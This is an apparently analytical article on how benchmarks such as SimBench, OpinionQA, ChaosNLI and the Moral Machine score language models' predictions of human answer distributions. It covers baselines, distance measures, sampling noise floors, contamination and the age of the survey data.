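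SocioBench's prompt describes one person by many traits at once, for example a 31-year-old Australian woman who finished high school, has a partner and isn't religious. The model must choose the answer this person gave. This also helps address the lack of combined traits, but SocioBench tests predictions of individual answers instead of distributions. The 14 models were right 33% to 39% of the time on average, compared with 22% for random guessing.

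These figures are hard to interpret. People with the same profile often disagree, so even the best possible method of predicting answers from profiles would be wrong about many of them. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. The human answers were concentrated on a few options, so always choosing the most popular one would probably be more accurate, without using any information about the respondent.

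Wang and colleagues compared models' accuracy across continents on two subjects, religion and social inequality. The models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania, and the researchers suggest that uneven training data cause such differences. But the sample for each subject has only 500 people, or about 17 to 20 per country, so the result for Africa may depend on a small number of respondents.

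## Why equal scores on two datasets do not mean equal accuracy

SimBench scores ChaosNLI, OpinionQA and the Moral Machine with the same formula, but equal scores can reflect very different errors because a score also depends on how divided the respondents were and how many answered. Results from the datasets' own measures are even harder to compare, because each measure penalizes different errors.

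### The same error under different measures

Suppose people's answers on a four-step scale split 50/30/15/5. One model's prediction is correct except that it moves 20 percentage points from the first answer to the second. Another model moves 20 points from the first answer to the fourth, and a third model moves only 10 points from the first to the fourth. The table compares them with the uniform baseline. The SimBench scores assume that this is the only question in the dataset.

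| Prediction | Total variation distance (TVD) | SimBench score | OpinionQA alignment | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/50/15/5 | 0.20 | 33 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 30/30/15/25 | 0.20 | 33 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 40/30/15/15 | 0.10 | 67 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

The first two predictions have the same TVD because it measures only how much probability is in the wrong place. OpinionQA's alignment also depends on how far that probability has to move. Moving 20 percentage points by one step lowers alignment by 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07, while moving them by three steps lowers it by 0.2. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers but still differs between the two predictions, because it is more sensitive to large relative changes. The second model's predicted share for the fourth answer is five times the share of people who chose it.

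Models can also rank differently depending on the measure. The third model's TVD is half the first model's, but its alignment is lower. A model could therefore rank above another on SimBench but below it on OpinionQA's own measure, even though both measures score the same predictions.

The uniform baseline gets an alignment of 0.75 on this question, so a score of 0.80 is only 0.05 higher. On SimBench, the same baseline scores 0. If alignment were rescaled so that the uniform baseline scored 0 and a perfect match 100, the first two models would score 73 and 20.

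Alignment also depends on the number of answer options. If everyone picks the first option and a model puts all its probability on the second, the model scores 0.67 on a four-step scale and 0.89 on a ten-step one. Liu and colleagues use the same formula for the World Values Survey, so their averages can be compared with OpinionQA's only if the scales have similar lengths.

A Moral Machine dilemma has two outcomes, so their order doesn't matter and alignment is 1 minus the TVD. However, most Moral Machine studies report AMCEs, which are averages over many dilemmas, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with people under 12 promotional conditions, shows how misleading averages can be. It includes a baseline that puts all its probability on the average human response for each condition. By construction, this baseline has no error in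 the averages, even though it predicts no disagreement.

### How the baseline changes the score

Suppose a model is off by 5 points on two questions with two answers each. People split 55/45 on one and 90/10 on the other. The uniform baseline is off by 5 points on the first question and 40 on the second. If each question is normalized by its own baseline, the scores are:

55/45 question: 100 × (1 − 0.05/0.05) = 0

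90/10 question: 100 × (1 − 0.05/0.40) = 87.5

SimBench instead divides by the baseline's average distance over the dataset, so equal errors within a dataset count equally. If these two questions were the whole dataset, that average would be 0.225, and the model would score 78 on both.

Scores on two datasets are not directly comparable when the baseline's average distance differs between them. If that distance is 0.15 on one dataset and 0.35 on another, the same 5-point error scores 67 on the first and 86 on the second. A model that scores 40 on both is off by 9 points on the first and 21 on the second.

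This affects SimBench's overall ranking too. Three of the models that Hu and colleagues tested have the same average TVD, 0.283, but their overall scores are 11.3, 13.3 and 15.9. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has a lower average TVD than Gemma 3 27B (0.263 against 0.272), which means smaller errors on average, but it also has a lower score (16.6 against 18.3). An error of the same size lowers the score more on a dataset where the uniform baseline does well, so models with the same average TVD can have different scores if their errors fall on different datasets.

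The 2025 draft by Hu and colleagues gives the formula that normalizes each question by its own baseline. But its scores for every model on every dataset match those in the final paper, so probably only the description changed. With the draft's formula, a few dilemmas with almost evenly divided responses could have made the Moral Machine scores far lower.

Hu and colleagues chose the uniform baseline because it uses no knowledge of people's answers, which gives a score of zero a clear meaning. But this baseline is much easier to beat on some datasets than on others. On OpinionQA's gun question, a prediction of 25% for each of the four real answers and 0% for "Refused" would score about 55 if that were the only question. That prediction requires knowing only that people rarely refuse to answer. Part of the models' lead on OpinionQA could come from knowing this.

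*Beyond Averages* also uses a stricter baseline, which predicts the human answers pooled over all conditions. A similar baseline for OpinionQA could use the average refusal rate, which would remove most of this advantage. It would change little for the Moral Machine, because people choose "stay" and "swerve" about half the time each.

### How much of the Moral Machine score comes from the baseline

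A small denominator pushes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Moral Machine score (−38.2) further below zero, but it can't by itself make the score negative.

The published results don't include the baseline's average distance for the Moral Machine alone, so this effect can't be calculated from them. But Hu and colleagues released data files that list the human shares for every case, and the average could be computed from those.

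Until then, we can only convert the score into errors under different assumptions. With two outcomes, the baseline's error is the majority's share minus 50%, and Claude's error is 1.38 times as large. The last column shows what the score would be if the gap between the two errors were divided by 0.335, the baseline's average error over SimBench's whole population-level test.

| Average majority | Baseline's TVD | Claude's TVD | Score with a denominator of 0.335 |
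|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.14 | −11 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.21 | −17 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.28 | −23 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.35 | −29 |

Over this range, the small denominator accounts for 25% to 70% of the negative score. Claude's average TVD on the population-level test is 0.197. Its raw error on the Moral Machine is no larger than usual if the average majority is about 64%, but if the average majority is 75%, the dilemmas really are much harder for it.

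The row that applies depends on the dilemmas in the sample. Visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time, so the last row would be a reasonable guess if most of the dilemmas were about age. Dilemmas about gender or fitness tend to divide people more evenly.

Claude's scores on the Moral Machine and ChaosNLI are 84 points apart, but in the regression that Hu and colleagues used to study entropy, raw errors on the two datasets differ by less than one percentage point for the same models at equal entropy. This is indirect evidence that the Moral Machine scores are low largely because people are divided, rather than because the subject is unusually hard to predict. However, the regression pools base and instruction-tuned models, so it may not describe Claude.

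### How much error comes from sampling

The table gives the average TVD between the true shares and a simple random sample, which is the floor for even a perfect forecast.

| True shares | 100 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| 60/35/5 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 50/30/15/5 | 0.061 | 0.009 |

ChaosNLI has 100 answers per question, while the OpinionQA questions in SimBench have about 5,300 on average, so sampling error is roughly seven times as large on ChaosNLI before survey weighting. Weighting narrows the gap somewhat. In Pew's July 2021 survey, it reduced precision as much as losing more than half of the respondents would have. At that rate, 5,000 weighted answers give about the same precision as 2,100 unweighted ones, which raises the 0.009 in the table to 0.013.

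These floors limit the best possible score. If the uniform baseline's average distance were 0.35 on both datasets, a model that predicted the true shares exactly would score about 87 on ChaosNLI and 96 on OpinionQA. For the Moral Machine, SimBench uses cases with as few as 100 answers, although the average is 4,601. On an evenly divided dilemma with 100 answers, a forecast of the true shares would differ from the observed shares by 4 percentage points on average. If the baseline distance were 0.15, that error would lower the score by 27 points.

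Some of SimBench's other datasets have much higher error floors. The choices between gambles have only 17 answers per question on average, so if the population were evenly split, a perfect forecast would typically miss by about 10 percentage points. This could partly explain the low scores on that dataset, which Hu and colleagues count as evidence of a value-action gap.

**The second panel in ChaosNLI.** The Jensen-Shannon distance has a similar floor. Suppose two groups of 100 people answer the same question, and their answers split 60/35/5 and 52/40/8. The distance between them is 0.063 with natural logarithms, although a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. For two random samples of n people from the same population, the average distance is approximately:

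distance ≈ c/(2√n)

Here c is 0.80 for questions with two answers and 1.25 for those with three. With 100 people in each sample, this gives 0.040 for two answers and 0.063 for three. The approximation is less accurate when an answer is very rare.

Nie and colleagues measured almost the same distances between their two panels of annotators:

| Part of ChaosNLI | Possible answers | Distance expected from sampling alone | Distance between the panels |
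|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 2 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| MNLI | 3 | 0.063 | 0.070 |

Nearly all of the difference between the panels can therefore be sampling error. The small excess on MNLI could come from the approximation or from a slight real difference between the groups.

A model could also score slightly better than the second panel. Both panels have sampling error, but a model that predicted the true shares exactly would have none. Its distance from the first panel would be about 0.044 on questions with three answers, smaller than the second panel's distance by a factor of √2. The best published distances on MNLI are much larger, at 0.17 to 0.21, so sampling error explains little of the models' current shortfall.

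### Different questions and prompts under the same name

Two studies can both report results on ChaosNLI but use very different questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models each voted on 1,000 ChaosNLI questions. The average total variation distance (TVD) between their votes and the human votes was 0.192 on the third of the questions where people agreed most, and 0.345 on the third where people agreed least. The same panel would therefore score much worse in a study that selected only divided questions.

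The paper attributes the larger error to models tending to make the same mistakes, but part of that error comes from having only nine votes. Nine independent votes drawn from the true shares would have an average TVD from those shares of about 0.09 on a question that splits 90/8/2, and 0.16 on one that splits 60/35/5.

OpinionQA comes in several versions. The original has 1,498 questions and SimBench keeps 736 of them, while *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) uses a version with 385 questions, each with five ordered answers and about 3,800 human responses. That paper treats the share of people who chose each answer as an uncertain estimate. It also shows how a model's errors are distributed across questions, not just their average, which helps distinguish a model that is slightly wrong on every question from one that is badly wrong on a few.

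The prompt can affect a score as much as the choice of questions does. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues tested models on the General Social Survey. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution was between 0.056 and 0.090 when the models gave single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they estimated the whole distribution.

Chen and colleagues overstate the second result when they describe it as essentially the human distribution. With natural logarithms, the 30/50/15/5 prediction in the first table has a divergence of only 0.025 from the human answers, but 20% of its probability would have to move to other options to match them.

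### Contamination

A model may do well on a dataset because its training text included the results. This contamination makes scores hard to compare if it affects one dataset more than another. Hu and colleagues give four reasons to expect little contamination in SimBench, but these reasons are more convincing for some datasets than for others.

Two of the reasons, the specialized file formats and the need to combine thousands of individual answers, apply best to the Moral Machine, where someone has to count the choices for each dilemma. For ChaosNLI, the counting is already done, and the files list each question's text with its votes. The paper by Nie and colleagues also prints some of the counts, including the 50/50 split on the parachute question. For OpinionQA, results for the US public are easy to find, but results for small demographic groups are harder to find.

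Hu and colleagues also give 60 as the best models' score on OpinionQA and argue that memorization would have produced far higher scores. In their own figures, four of the top five models score above 60, and partial memorization could still have contributed. If a model had memorized a quarter of the results exactly and scored 55 on the rest, its total would be about 66.

The steady improvement with model size may be a sign of real ability, but contamination could produce the same pattern, because larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text.

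Memorization doesn't always improve a model's score. The original SNLI and MNLI labels had been public for years before ChaosNLI, and a model that memorized them might assign them too much probability, even where the new annotators preferred a different label.

SimBench has made contamination more likely because its public files list each question with the exact share of people who chose each answer, in the same form that models are asked to predict. The 45 models in the paper were released before these files, but later models may have trained on them. A newer model's higher score is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it would have been in 2025.

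A more direct test would use new questions of the same kind, answered by people after the model's training cutoff. If people were as divided on the new questions as on the old ones, but the model did much worse on the new ones, memorization would be a likely explanation.

### The age of the human answers

As of December 2026, the answers in OpinionQA are five to nine years old, and those from the Moral Machine are about nine or ten. If opinion has changed since then, a model can lose points for predicting current opinion correctly. Suppose 60% of people supported a policy in 2017 and 70% support it now. A model that predicts 70% is right about current opinion, but its error on the 2017 data is 10 percentage points.

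The noise floor doesn't include error caused by changes in opinion over several years, because a second sample from the same month shows only how much answers vary by chance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SimBench's data come from fixed points in time and can't be used to test whether models follow shifts in opinion.

For the Moral Machine, the change could be substantial, since Awad and colleagues thought that deaths caused by self-driving cars might affect people's views. Inside Science's report on the results, *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (October 2018), mentions a fatal collision involving a self-driving Uber car. The last of the nearly 40 million choices date from December 2017, so none of them reflect that collision or anything since.

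Older results have had more time to spread through the text that models learn from. This contamination may raise scores, while changes in opinion since the data were collected lower them. Because the two effects can partly cancel out, a stable score over several generations of models doesn't show that either is small.

### What a sound comparison reports

A comparison of a model's results on two of these datasets should include at least the following:

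- The raw distance on each dataset, using the same measure. For Jensen-Shannon results, this includes the base of the logarithm and whether the figure is the distance or the divergence.
- The uniform baseline's distance on the same questions, along with a stronger baseline such as the pooled human answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* recommends three to five statistical baselines, because a ranking of language models alone can't reveal that all of them do worse than a simple method without one.
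- The noise floor, estimated from the number of answers per question and any survey weights, or measured with a second group of people.
- The full prompt, including whether the model gave its own answer or a forecast, how the researchers obtained its distribution, and which population and year the prompt named.
- The exact set of questions, with the entropy of the human answers, the treatment of refusals and the dates when people answered.
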